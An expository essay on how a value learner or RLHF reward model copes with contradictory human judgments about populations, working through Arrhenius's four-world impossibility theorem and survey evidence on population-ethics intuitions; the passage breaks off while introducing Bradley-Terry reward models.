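# Learning values about populations from people whose judgments contradict each other

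## Why one person's judgments about populations can contradict each other

In value learning, a machine tries to infer what people value from their judgments or choices, so that nobody has to write the values down beforehand. The machine, called a value learner, then evaluates outcomes by what it has inferred. This approach is appealing because people often find it easier to say which of two outcomes is better than to state the rule behind their answer. It runs into trouble when one person's judgments cannot all be true together, and some of the clearest examples come from population ethics.

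Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes that differ in how many people live, who they are, and how well off they are. Gustaf Arrhenius (2017), in *Précis Population Ethics*, points out that debates about fair distribution usually assume a fixed group of people, whereas climate policy, like any large social decision, changes how many people will live and who they will be. He imagines one future with ten billion people per generation whose lives are barely worth living, and another with about one billion per generation who live long and very good lives. He supposes that most people would prefer the second. Peter Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that even software that helps a hospital allocate doctors' time, laboratory tests and money faces similar comparisons, because it has to trade off the life span,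 quality of life and fertility of many people, whether or not anyone intended it to.

### Ways of ranking populations

A welfare level measures how good a whole life is for the person who lives it. Zero is neutral, and a life above zero is worth living. Here, level 100 stands for a very good life, and levels 1, 2 and 3 stand for lives barely worth living. In *An Intrapersonal Addition Paradox*, Nebel (2019) describes lives barely worth living as painless but drab, with only simple pleasures. The British philosopher Derek Parfit called such pleasures "muzak and potatoes".

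A population axiology ranks possible populations as better or worse. In *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions*, Arrhenius (1999) bases this ranking on the relation "at least as good as". He requires only that every population is at least as good as itself and that the relation is transitive, meaning that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. One population is better than another when it is at least as good and the reverse does not hold. The ranking may have gaps, where neither of two populations is at least as good as the other. Things other than welfare, such as liberty or fairness, may also matter, but the comparisons hold everything except welfare equal.

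The two simplest axiologies are the total view, which ranks populations by the sum of their welfare, and the average view, which ranks them by mean welfare. They agree whenever two populations are the same size, but can rank them in opposite orders when the sizes differ. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Repugnant Conclusion*, the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick came close to seeing what the total view implies when he wrote that population should grow until total happiness, not average happiness, is greatest.

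This leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, which Parfit set out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In the formulation quoted in Ryberg's *Repugnant Conclusion* (2019), for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, there must be some much larger population that would be better, other things being equal, even though all its members have lives barely worth living. The total view implies this because a small positive value per person, multiplied by enough people, exceeds any given total. Parfit found the conclusion "very hard to accept", and most people share his reaction, according to Venkatesh's *Repugnance and Perfection*.

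The average view avoids it, but has other implications that few philosophers want to accept. The view implies that a world with one person is better than a world with a vast, very happy population if that person's life is slightly better than the lives in that population. It also implies that a world with millions of lives of torture is better than a world with one such life if the torture of the millions is very slightly milder.

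Parfit's mere addition paradox reaches the Repugnant Conclusion by comparing populations pair by pair, without summing anything, so giving up the total view is not enough to avoid that conclusion. The argument is about as old as the field. Nebel notes that Parfit was circulating a draft as early as 1973, and that others were discussing the argument in print before he published his own version in 1982.

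### Four worlds and four judgments

A theorem from Arrhenius's doctoral thesis, *Future Generations* (2000), is a particularly compact version of the paradox. No population axiology satisfies all four of its conditions, though each is plausible on its own. Teruji Thomas proves the theorem in three lines in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*. The four worlds in the table follow the steps of that proof, with numbers filled in.

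| | Who lives, and how well | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 1 billion people at level 100 | 100 billion | 100 |
| World 2 | 1 billion at 101 and 199 billion at 1 | 300 billion | 1.5 |
| World 3 | 200 billion at 2 | 400 billion | 2 |
| World 4 | 200 billion at 3 | 600 billion | 3 |

The *addition judgment* is that World 2 is at least as good as World 1. Everyone in World 1 is a little better off in World 2, and the other 199 billion people have lives worth living. The general condition behind the judgment is Dominance Addition, under which adding lives with positive welfare and also raising everybody else's welfare does not make a population worse. The gain to everybody else matters because, as Arrhenius reports in his 1999 paper, Parfit himself had doubts about adding people who are much worse off than the rest when the rest gain nothing by it. Someone might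 well think that extra lives add no value of their own, but, as Nebel presents the case, it is odd to think that their existence could "swallow up" a benefit to every person in the original population.

The *equality judgment* is that World 3 is at least as good as World 2. If the same 200 billion people live in both, the best-off billion drop from 101 to 2, a loss of 99 billion levels in all, and the other 199 billion rise by one level each, a gain of 199 billion. So the total and the average go up, and the inequality disappears. The corresponding condition, Inequality Aversion, is that for any three welfare levels and any number of people at the highest, there is some number of people at the lowest such that bringing everyone to the middle level is at least as good as leaving them where they are.

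The *dominance judgment*, that World 4 is better than World 3, hardly needs defending. Both worlds have 200 billion people, but everyone in World 4 is at level 3 and everyone in World 3 is at level 2. Arrhenius describes the general condition, Egalitarian Dominance, as about as uncontroversial as anything in the field.

The last judgment, the *quality judgment*, is that World 1, where a billion people have splendid lives, is at least as good as World 4, where 200 billion have drab lives. The matching Quality Condition is that at least one perfectly equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare, whatever its size. Anyone who accepts this condition rejects the Repugnant Conclusion.

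### How the contradiction follows

Begin with the quality judgment: World 1 is at least as good as World 4. By the addition judgment, World 2 is at least as good as World 1, so by transitivity World 2 is at least as good as World 4. By the equality judgment, World 3 is at least as good as World 2, so by transitivity again World 3 is at least as good as World 4. But the dominance judgment is that World 4 is *better* than World 3, which means precisely that World 3 is not at least as good as World 4. With ≥ for "at least as good as" and > for "better than":

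World 3 ≥ World 2 ≥ World 1 ≥ World 4, and yet World 4 > World 3.

The derivation uses transitivity twice, to join the first three judgments into a chain, and some philosophers have rejected transitivity for that reason. No step adds up welfare. The totals and averages in the table show how two particular axiologies would rank the worlds, but someone who thinks it absurd to put a number on a life can still follow the derivation, as long as she grants that some lives go better than others.

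Allowing some populations to be incomparable does not by itself remove the conflict either. Arrhenius usually words the addition condition cautiously, saying that World 1 is *not better* than World 2, which leaves open that the two are incomparable. Thomas shows that this wording is enough for a contradiction. World 4 is better than World 3, which is at least as good as World 2, so World 4 is better than World 2. If World 1 is at least as good as World 4, then World 1 is also better than World 2, which contradicts the addition condition.

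The contradiction does not depend on these particular numbers. If 199 billion small gains are too few to make up for what the best-off billion lose, we can add more. Inequality Aversion requires only that *some* number would suffice, and the Quality Condition holds against drab populations of every size, so Worlds 2, 3 and 4 can be as large as needed. If a billion people at level 100 are not worth more than every drab population, however large, we can start with a happy population that is and build the other three worlds from there.

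With these numbers, one can avoid the contradiction only by holding that *no* number of gains from 1 to 2 could compensate for the fall from 101 to 2. Thomas thinks that this is hard to maintain if neighbouring welfare levels differ by as little as the welfare in a gram of chocolate. One can then get from the top to the bottom in a finite number of tiny steps, and it would be strange if one of those steps mattered categorically more than the rest. But Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, defended such a view, a form of lexical superiority on which some goods outrank any quantity of lesser ones.

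Without such moves, a person always has to give something up. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, treat it as proven that nobody can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion without rejecting something else.

### Disagreement, error and contradiction

A learner can receive all four judgments as data for different reasons, and only one of those reasons is that a single person holds contradictory views. The difference is easiest to see in people who are consistent. Arrhenius (1999) uses a few toy principles to show that each condition in a related theorem can fail while the others hold, and the same method works here.

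| How the person ranks worlds | Resulting order, best first | Judgment given up |
|---|---|---|
| By total welfare | 4, 3, 2, 1 | Quality |
| By average welfare | 1, 4, 3, 2 | Addition |
| By the welfare of the best-off | 2, 1, 4, 3 | Equality |
| All worlds equally good | 1, 2, 3 and 4 tied | Dominance |

Suppose that three people answer the four questions, one ranking by the total, one by the average and one by the best-off. None of them contradicts herself. Yet two of the three endorse the addition judgment, two the equality judgment, two the quality judgment, and all three the dominance judgment. A learner that pools the answers by majority therefore ends up with the full contradictory set, although nobody in the group holds it. The contradiction comes from **disagreement** between people, an old problem with its own theory. The best-known result is Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no election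 can combine individual rankings into a social ranking in a fully satisfactory way. Eckersley distinguishes this problem from the one in the population theorems. Arrow's theorem is about combining what different people want, whereas in the population case there may be no satisfactory trade-off even before anyone combines different people's rankings. A learner can at least avoid confusing the two problems by recording who gave which answer.

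**Random error** produces a different pattern over repeated questions. Suppose a person ranks worlds by total welfare but has an independent 10% chance of slipping on each question. In about 7% of rounds (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), she will slip only on the quality question and give the four contradictory judgments. But if we ask her that question a hundred times, she will prefer World 4 about ninety times, so her usual answer will match her ranking.

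Someone who holds all four judgments and slips at the same rate will express all four in about 66% of rounds. Each judgment will appear in about 90% of rounds, whether there are a hundred rounds or ten thousand. More rounds won't reveal a consistent ranking, because she doesn't have one. She may have thought about each comparison for years without ever considering the four together. This is a **contradiction** in the strict sense, because her answers accurately record her judgments and those judgments cannot all be true.

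In practice, these cases can be hard to tell apart. Somebody who gives the quality judgment six times out of ten might be careless, or might feel the pull of both answers every time, and a learner can't determine which from the frequencies alone. But some cases are clear, and in clear cases of the third kind, the usual remedies for messy data (more subjects, more repetitions, a better average) don't help because there is no error to correct.

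### What the proof leaves undecided

A person who steadily holds all four judgments can be consistent only by giving up one of them or transitivity. Victor Moberger (2024), in *Impossible Ethics*, quotes Arrhenius concluding from one of his later theorems that at least one of our considered moral beliefs is false. The contradiction doesn't show which one. Any three of the four judgments are consistent, as the table of rankings shows, and any three of them, with transitivity, imply that the fourth is false. The same results can therefore be presented in different ways. Arrhenius presents his theorems as showing that certain conditions are incompatible with the Quality Condition, while Thomas presents them as showing that the other conditions *imply* the Repugnant Conclusion. A reader who likes the total view can take Thomas's version as a proof of that conclusion. Nebel, who is happy neither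 to accept the conclusion nor to reject a premise of his own related argument, calls that argument a paradox rather than a proof.

Some philosophers would resist the word "false" here. The passage that Moberger discusses is part of a debate about whether such theorems threaten the idea of moral truth altogether. A value learner doesn't need that debate to be settled, because no theorem changes the fact that the person *judges* World 1 to be at least as good as World 4. But the theorem rules out any single transitive ranking that agrees with all of her judgments. If the learner outputs a number for each world, it needs four numbers with u(2) ≥ u(1), u(3) ≥ u(2), u(4) > u(3) and u(1) ≥ u(4), but no such numbers exist.

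If it is certain that at least one of the four judgments is false, their probabilities of being false must sum to at least 1, so the average is at least one in four. If transitivity is also in doubt, the average across the four judgments and transitivity is at least one in five. A learner that assumes transitivity and assigns 95% probability to each of the four judgments has therefore made a mistake, even if the person herself would report 95% confidence in each.

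An inconsistency among plausible claims is a problem, but it does not by itself discredit all of them. Moberger compares the situation to a lottery with a trillion tickets and one winner. One can be almost certain that any given ticket will lose. These trillion judgments cannot all be true, yet nobody concludes that people are hopeless at judging lottery tickets. The comparison is less reassuring with four claims than with a trillion, but three of the four may still be sound.

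Moberger also argues that a claim can be singled out for rejection if it rests on different considerations from the others, so that rejecting it does not undermine them, and if it is clearly less compelling than they are. The others can then serve as premises in an argument against it. But he warns that the others taken *jointly* may be no more compelling than that claim. Applied to the four worlds, these criteria probably protect the dominance judgment, which is hard to doubt and compares populations of equal size. They help much less in deciding between addition, equality and quality, which is where people who have studied the theorem disagree.

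Asking more questions of the same kind would not help the learner resolve the contradiction. It could give the same person a thousand new comparisons, with ten billion people in place of one, or level 90 in place of 100. But the four conditions are general, and if she holds them in general, her judgments about the new worlds will form new circles. Recruiting a thousand more people who think as she does would have the same result. Eckersley makes this point about systems trained on human feedback. He argues that if the training produces a utility function or any other complete ranking, the problem persists at every stage, because the conflict is present in the human supervisors' pairwise choices as well as in the principles that philosophers write down. More answers of this kind make the learner surer of what the person judges, but to find out which of her judgments is mistaken, it would need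 other evidence, such as how she came to have a judgment or what she gives up once someone has shown her the circle.

### People who do not hold all four

Eckersley's remark about supervisors is an inference from the theorems, but a theorem cannot establish that anyone holds its premises. Arrhenius is confident that people do hold them, and in the 2017 précis he describes the conditions of his theorems as ones that everyone seems to agree a reasonable moral theory must fulfil.

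Simon Knutsson (2024) thinks the claim is overstated. In his view, adding people never makes an outcome better in itself, an empty world is the best possible one, and no amount of happiness can counterbalance somebody else's suffering. He objects that most of Arrhenius's impossibility theorems assume the opposite about suffering, namely that moving enough people from a barely good life to an excellent one can make up for a worse life for somebody below zero.

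The objection is correct about most of the theorems but does not apply to this one. Thomas reconstructs six, and according to his list of their premises, the third through sixth use a condition of the kind Knutsson has in mind. The theorem about the four worlds is the second, and nobody in Worlds 1 to 4 lives below zero. Inequality Aversion, in its general form, covers negative levels, but the proof applies it only to levels 101, 2 and 1. A person could therefore agree with Knutsson that happiness never counterbalances suffering and still contradict herself by holding all four judgments.

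Knutsson knows this, and sets the second theorem aside for another reason. He denies that positive welfare exists, and if he is right, the four worlds are impossible as described. He recommends ranking worlds by suffering alone, but that would make four worlds without any suffering equally good, which means giving up the dominance judgment, and few people will do that.

He also observes, more importantly for a learner, that when philosophers describe lives of low positive welfare in any detail, the people in them tend to suffer, have disorders, or get a bad start in life. Even when the description leaves such things out, it is easy to imagine boredom and dissatisfaction. Someone who pictures the 199 billion extra people of World 2 this way may well reject the addition judgment. Her rejection would then be evidence about her view of suffering, and hardly any evidence about her view of adding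 lives that are good on the whole.

Others refuse it on principle. On a critical-level view, a life adds value to the world only if its welfare exceeds some positive threshold, and in the common version, lives below the threshold reduce the world's value. If the threshold is 10, World 1 scores 90 billion and World 2 scores minus 1,700 billion, because each of the 199 billion extra lives subtracts 9. Worlds 3 and 4 score minus 1,600 billion and minus 1,400 billion. The order from best to worst is 1, 4, 3, 2, the same as on the average view. So even when a person is consistent, a learner cannot tell from this ranking whether she cares about averages, believes a life must reach a certain standard to make the world better, or imagined that the people at level 1 were in pain.

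## What people answer when asked about populations

A value learner gets answers to particular questions, mostly from people who have never thought about population ethics, and never encounters the general conditions of Arrhenius's theorem. Psychologists had published almost nothing on such answers before *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022), which reports nine online experiments with participants in the United States. The abstract gives the number of participants as 5,776, but the recruitment figures for the nine experiments add up to 4,776, of whom 4,191 passed the researchers' checks.

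Most of the experiments used a happiness scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) through 0 (neutral) to +100 (the best bliss imaginable). On that scale, the drab lives of Worlds 3 and 4 would be just above 0. Caviola and colleagues link an answer to *totalism* when it fits the total view and to *averagism* when it fits the average view.

### Larger populations and happier ones

If people followed the average view, they would not care how many equally happy people there are. To test this, the researchers asked 789 people to compare civilisations that differed only in size. About half read that everyone in both civilisations was happy, with a life well worth living, and the rest read that everyone was unhappy. Both civilisations would last for millions of years on several Earth-like planets, with no shortage of resources and no overpopulation. Participants answered on a scale from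 1 (a strong preference for the smaller civilisation) to 7 (a strong preference for the larger), with 4 meaning no preference.

Participants preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000, with a mean of 5.12. The mean dropped to 4.33 for 1 million against 10 million, and to 3.71 for 1 billion against 10 billion, so at that size they slightly preferred the smaller civilisation. These answers fit neither the total view, on which the larger civilisation is ten times as good in all three comparisons, nor the average view, on which the two are always equally good.

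A learner that took the participants' answers at face value would infer that ten billion happy lives are worth less than one billion. Scope insensitivity, the tendency to neglect the size of a problem, could weaken a preference for the larger number but wouldn't by itself reverse it. The learner could explain the answers by inferring that people have an ideal population size in mind, and when the researchers asked for one, the median answer for a happy civilisation was 1.5 million. But all participants also rated civilisations whose inhabitants had exactly neutral lives, where neither view gives a reason to prefer one size to another. Those mean ratings fell from 4.65 to 3.48, nearly as much as for the happy civilisations, so most of the reversal probably has little to do with the value of happy lives. Several participants wrote that they worried about crowding, although the instructions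 had ruled it out.

When the civilisations were unhappy, people preferred the smaller one more strongly as size increased, with the mean response falling from 3.04 to 2.32. Yet the median ideal size for an unhappy civilisation was 100, not zero. The researchers could not explain this, but they suggest that people may value the continued existence of humanity for its own sake.

Another 825 people compared civilisations with equal totals, such as 4,000 people at level 60 and 6,000 at level 40. The total view ranks these equally, but people clearly preferred the smaller, happier civilisation, with a mean of 2.28. The preference was just as strong when the numbers were in the billions. When asked, only 47% said the totals were equal, and just 35% of those who saw happy civilisations could calculate the total for the first one. A common mistake was to answer "60", without multiplying by the number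 of people. But the preference remained when the researchers excluded everyone who had made any such error, so bad arithmetic does not explain the preference for a high average.

When average and total happiness favour different populations, people trade one off against the other, but only up to a point. The 461 participants compared 1,000 people at happiness level 100 with larger, less happy civilisations. Some were told to follow their gut reaction, and others to think long and hard. In the table, 1 is definitely choosing the thousand and 7 is definitely choosing the larger civilisation. The means are from participants who saw happy civilisations.

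| Alternative to 1,000 people at level 100 | Its total welfare, as a multiple of theirs | Mean answer, gut reaction | Mean answer, careful thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 at 90 | 90 | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 at 70 | 70 | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 at 50 | 50 | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 million at 50 | 500 | 2.87 | 3.49 |
| 1 billion at 50 | 500,000 | 2.91 | 3.55 |

People accepted a fall in average happiness from 100 to 90 in exchange for a hundredfold increase in population, and at 70 they were about evenly balanced between the two civilisations. At 50 they preferred the smaller civilisation of a thousand people, and making the larger one ten thousand times larger again barely changed their preference. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people want average happiness to reach some minimum, apparently above 50, and that no increase in population makes up for falling short of it.

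This is the best evidence so far that ordinary people would give the quality judgment. World 4 has only six times the total welfare of World 1, and a life at level 3 is far worse than a life at level 50, so someone who turns down a billion people at 50 would presumably turn down World 4 too. The researchers expect the same, though none of their experiments included lives at level 1. But a dislike of enormous numbers would also push people towards World 1, so a learner could easily record the quality judgment from someone who was mainly reacting to the size of the population.

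How people understood the levels is also somewhat unclear. Of the 622 people who signed up for this experiment, 159 could not say correctly how someone at level 0 feels, and 96 of those thought this person would be extremely unhappy. On that reading, level 50 is the middle of the scale, and a billion people at 50 might all have lives of no particular value. The researchers excluded these participants and report that including them would not have changed the pattern.

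A person could give every answer in the table without contradiction by requiring a minimum average and considering the number of people only above it. Different people took part in different experiments, so conflicting results from two experiments may only reflect disagreement between people.

### The same person in the abstract and in the concrete

In one experiment, the same people were asked about the same issue in two ways. In the first part, 482 participants compared two civilisations. One had 1,000 people at happiness level 100, and the other had 1,000 people at level 100 plus another 1,000 at level 10, 50 or 90. Participants were told to ignore inequality, because the two groups lived too far apart ever to meet. In the unhappy condition, participants saw the same levels with minus signs.

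| Level of the extra 1,000 people | Happy, gut reaction | Happy, careful thought | Unhappy, gut reaction | Unhappy, careful thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (or −10) | 2.71 | 3.39 | 2.27 | 2.46 |
| 50 (or −50) | 3.11 | 3.86 | 2.61 | 2.98 |
| 90 (or −90) | 4.17 | 4.48 | 3.30 | 3.65 |

A mean below 4 is averagist and a mean above 4 is totalist. In the unhappy columns, a mean below 4 therefore indicates that people preferred the civilisation with *more* miserable people. They leaned that way even when the extra people lived at −90, close to the worst suffering imaginable. The average view can imply this preference, which most philosophers regard as a decisive objection to it.

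Afterwards, the researchers asked in general terms how good or bad it is for new happy people to come into existence if their lives are worth living but less happy than the current average. The mean answer was 4.85, on the good side of the scale. The matching question about people who are unhappy, but less so than the average, had a mean answer of 3.31, on the bad side. The usual answer was therefore totalist for the general questions but averagist for the concrete comparisons. This combination of answers was given by 27% of participants in the happy condition and 35% in the unhappy condition.

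No other published result comes as close to showing that individuals contradict themselves about populations. But the percentages may overstate how many people do. The general question doesn't specify how far below average the new people are, and the researchers classified each person by their average answer across the three comparisons. Someone who welcomes extra people at level 90 and strongly objects to them at level 10 could be classified as averagist and still think that adding happy people is generally good. This explanation is less plausible for the unhappy condition, because people leaned towards the larger population at all three levels.

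The wording also differed. The concrete questions described two separate civilisations and didn't mention adding anyone, and Caviola and colleagues think that people may have judged each civilisation as a whole. Someone who judges the larger unhappy civilisation this way sees that half of its people have escaped the worst fate. Others may have thought a life at −10 was worth living. The researchers excluded 67 people who refused to accept that lives below zero are not worth living, but some of those who accepted this premise may not have kept it in mind when they answered.

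Some people may also have answered by mistake. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens with population questions, but in 2024 Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, reported how often people changed their answers about which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 of these questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six pairs of patients appeared in every session. The larger of the two studies covered 52 people. They gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on pairs where almost everyone agreed, but departed from it 12% to 14% of the time on the three controversial pairs. Only 5 of the 52 never changed an answer to any of the six repeated pairs.

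If people also slip 13% of the time on population questions, someone with a consistent view would accidentally combine a totalist general answer with an averagist concrete one about 11% of the time (0.13 × 0.87), whichever view she held. The observed rates of 27% and 35% are well above that. The calculation proves little by itself, because people may slip more often on questions as strange as these. Still, it would be surprising if slips accounted for the whole difference, so some of these people probably do hold both judgments.

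In the kidney study, carelessness does not seem to explain why people changed their answers. Boerstler and colleagues found that people took longer on average over answers that departed from their usual choice, and changed their minds more often about patients who scored nearly equal by the weights their own choices implied. The researchers then fitted a separate statistical model to each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients, compared with 89% for a simulated person who applied one fixed rule throughout. Models of different people agreed on about 73%, though this figure isn't strictly comparable because those models drew on all of each person's sessions. A single round of answers is evidently an unreliable guide to a person's settled view.

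For the four worlds, the gap between general and concrete answers matters most to the addition judgment. A learner that asked people in general terms whether it is good to add people with lives worth living would probably conclude that they accept it. A learner that showed the same people World 1 and World 2 side by side might conclude that they reject it, and they would then look like consistent followers of the average view. Neither result is certain, because the original billion people also gain a level each in World 2, and Caviola and colleagues never included such a gain. But the wording alone could determine whether a learner finds a contradiction in someone's answers.

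### What a prompt to think harder does

People's more careful answers might show which of their judgments to keep. The instructions in the two tables make it possible to test this, because the researchers assigned them at random. Participants were told either to answer quickly and follow their first gut reaction, or to think long and hard and not follow that reaction blindly.

In both experiments, the prompt to reflect moved answers slightly towards the total view. It accounted for about 2% of the variation in answers once other factors were set aside (partial eta squared was 0.02 in each experiment). For happy civilisations with extra people, the mean across the three comparisons rose from 3.33 to 3.91. For unhappy ones it rose from 2.73 to 3.03, which on its own was not statistically significant. In most comparisons, people remained on the averagist side after reflecting.

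The economist Dean Spears found a related pattern when he asked Americans about a couple with two children who are deciding whether to have another (*The Asymmetry of Population Ethics*, 2019). Respondents said whether certain prospects should count morally for or against having the child, including an especially happy life for the child and an especially unhappy one, not worth living. Many philosophers find it intuitive that only the unhappy life gives a moral reason, a view known as the Asymmetry. Nearly three-quarters of respondents counted both. According to Caviola and colleagues, only 15% gave the strictly asymmetric answer.

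People who saw the happy life first were more likely to give the asymmetric pattern than those who saw the unhappy life first. This happened mainly among people who scored low on the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short mathematical problems with tempting wrong answers. In a further experiment, Spears described the child's life by its place on a ladder from 0 (the worst possible life) to 10 (the best), and gave half of the respondents the test before the moral question to encourage reflection. As the quality of a good life increased, these respondents' tendency to count it in favour of having the child rose more steeply than the other respondents' did.

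In both sets of experiments, people who reflected more gave somewhat more weight to additional happy lives. For several reasons, this evidence doesn't support the conclusion that people believe the total view once they stop to think.

The averagist answer was often easier to work out. When everyone in a civilisation has the same level, the average is printed on the page, but participants have to multiply to get the total. Caviola and colleagues predicted the effect of reflection partly for this reason, and they think it quite possible that reflection would favour the average if the total were easier to see. If so, the prompt to reflect shows which calculation people skip when they are in a hurry, and a designer could reverse the result by printing the totals. This explanation is less convincing for the experiment with extra people, where participants could not read either figure straight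 off the page.

The instruction itself may also have influenced the answers. It warned people against blindly following their first reaction and told them they might come to disagree with it. Some participants could have taken this as a hint that the obvious answer was wrong.

Longer reflection does not settle the matter either. Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, compared 137 Princeton students taking a semester of moral philosophy with 62 students who did not take the course. The philosophy students changed their views on controversies such as eating meat and the death penalty more, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, and came to rely more on deliberation and less on intuition. Only the decline in reliance on intuition was associated with changed views. Students who deliberated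 more became more confident but were no more likely to change their minds. Half of the philosophy students were also asked to reflect in their weekly discussions on how intuition can bias judgment. The results of this were largely null, though the study may have been too small to detect an effect.

A learner that gave extra weight to confident, well-considered answers could therefore end up favouring whatever people believed before they started thinking. If it favoured the answers that change under reflection, it would need a reason to believe they change for the better. Spears accepts that experiments cannot supply this reason. He draws on a proposal by the psychologist Joshua Greene that people should trust controlled reasoning over gut reactions when a moral problem is unfamiliar, but presents it as an additional moral premise. Caviola and colleagues likewise say they do not claim that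 totalism is the more rational principle.

### Doubts about the question and the average answer

The experiments on population judgments have had little follow-up. David Reinstein and others at The Unjournal, an organisation that arranges public reviews of research, commissioned two expert evaluations of the nine experiments. In his published summary of the evaluations, Reinstein considers the work a strong start but reports that searches found no studies that built on it.

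Stijn Bruers, one of the evaluators, doubts that people's answers would stay the same in other contexts. He suggests asking whether people still prefer population A to population B once population C becomes an option, or once they learn that their choice leads towards a repugnant conclusion. Changes like these would be a problem for a value learner, because all the data about the four worlds compare only two at a time. If a person prefers World 2 to World 1 when those are the only options, but prefers World 1 when World 4 is also available, then her answers about pairs do not combine into a single ranking, and linking them into a circle would not be justified either.

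Some of the experimental results already suggest such dependence on the question. When participants judged a whole world in which some people were happy and others equally intensely unhappy, they wanted about 62% to be happy before they called the world better than nothing, so they seem to have given suffering extra weight. Yet when other participants judged the *addition* of one person to a world, they considered a person at +100 about as good as a person at −100 was bad. The researchers suspect that people draw on different considerations when they judge a whole and when they judge a change. Bruers makes the simpler suggestion of asking what percentage of unhappy people would make the world overall *negative*. If people also wanted well over half to be unhappy before calling the world negative, they would be cautious in both directions, and the apparent extra weight on suffering would disappear.

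The anonymous second evaluator objects that the set-up forces people into a utilitarian framework. In several experiments, the researchers excluded participants who refused to accept the happiness scale, though some may have had good reasons to refuse. In the researchers' defence, when one experiment offered the option "This question doesn't make sense to me / I don't know", fewer than 2% chose it. But that option would not have suited someone who understood the question and thought the two worlds incomparable.

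The same evaluator points out that an average of different moral positions may not be anyone's position. The answers varied enough to make this a serious worry. If participants had picked numbers from 1 to 7 at random, the standard deviation would have been 2. It was 1.99 for the comparison of 1 billion happy people with 10 billion, and close to 2 for many of the other comparisons. The mean of 3.71 therefore combines the answers of some people who strongly favour the larger civilisation, some who strongly favour the smaller one, and many in between.

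An earlier survey by Spears, which Caviola and colleagues summarise, shows this division more clearly. His respondents ranked populations of either "10 billion" or "many more" people. When the lives were excellent, 46% preferred the larger population, compared with 35% when the lives were merely good. When the lives were bad, 69% preferred the smaller population. Only 12% were indifferent to size at a fixed quality of life, as the average view requires. Here too, some respondents mentioned overpopulation. If a learner reduced these people to one typical respondent, that respondent would not match any of them.

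No study has directly tested the equality judgment. The nearest evidence is about health care rationing, a different moral question. In *Inconsistency in moral judgements*, Luptáková (2025) asked a representative sample of 389 people in the United Kingdom to choose between relieving large health burdens for one group and smaller burdens for another group that was at least as numerous. Common principles for setting priorities in health imply that a very large number of minor burdens can outweigh a severe one. When the groups were equal in size, 44% of respondents did not always put the more severely burdened first. Most of the others, who always did, rejected this kind of unlimited aggregation.

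People who refuse to let small benefits add up without limit might also not accept that 199 billion gains of one level make up for what the best-off billion lose between World 2 and World 3. But the people with most at stake in the rationing cases were badly off, while in World 2 they are the best off. Concern for the worst-off therefore counts against aggregation in the rationing cases but supports the equality judgment here. Also, Luptáková measured a gap between people's decisions and official principles, which doesn't show that any respondent contradicted herself.

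### When people look at their own answers again

A learner might avoid some of these difficulties by letting people reconsider. *Fallible but improvable*, a study for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, tested this with moral cases that were not about populations. In the main experiment, 1,313 people rated five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale. A consistent person would give both cases in a pair the same rating, but people gave different ratings in 62% of pairs. The average difference across all pairs was only about one point.

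Everyone then answered again, under one of three conditions. People who saw the cases on separate screens, as before, reduced their inconsistency by 23% on average. People who saw both cases of a pair on the same screen reduced it by 38%. The last group saw their original answers, had to say whether those answers were consistent, and then judged the cases side by side. They reduced their inconsistency by 48%, but the difference from 38% could be due to chance (p = 0.069). The share of inconsistencies that people removed completely was almost the same whether they were asked about consistency (51%) or not (52%).

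Random variation can explain only part of the improvement. It would bring some pairs with different ratings closer together on a second try, but the total inconsistency score, which also covers pairs that were consistent at first, fell from 5.16 to 3.16. People seem to want their judgments to fit together, and seeing the conflict helps. Even so, 30% of the inconsistent pairs stayed exactly as inconsistent, and 7% got worse. Some people acknowledged their inconsistency but left it in place, while others reduced theirs without acknowledging it.

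The four judgments about populations would be a harder test. With two equivalent cases, anyone can see that consistency requires giving both the same rating, and a person can do that by changing either one. But any three of her answers about the four worlds are consistent with each other. To see the contradiction, she would need to look at all four together with the steps that connect them, and she would still have to decide which one to change.

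Apparently nobody has put all the premises of a population paradox to the same people on a useful scale. The only known attempt is an informal survey with 14 respondents. Even if half of them had accepted every premise, the share in the wider population could plausibly be anything from 23% to 77%.

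## What preference learning does with contradictory judgments

Even if a learner knows for certain that one person holds all four judgments about the four worlds, it still has to turn them into something it can use to evaluate other outcomes. The standard method is to fit a reward model, a program that gives every option a single number, its score. Companies that build language models do this in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, then train the language model to write replies with high scores. The same method can score populations.

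### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(i) is the score of World i, the probability that a person chooses World i over World j is

P(i over j) = σ(r(i) − r(j)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gaps matter, since adding the same amount to every score doesn't change any prediction.

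The learner looks for the scores that maximise the likelihood, which is the product of the probabilities that the formula gives to the recorded answers. In practice, developers minimise the average of −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which leads to the same scores. The term for an answer with a predicted probability of 98% is 0.02, and the term for one with a predicted probability of 2% is 3.9, so confident wrong predictions raise the average far more than confident correct ones. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual set-up, in which a small extra layer on a language model outputs the score.

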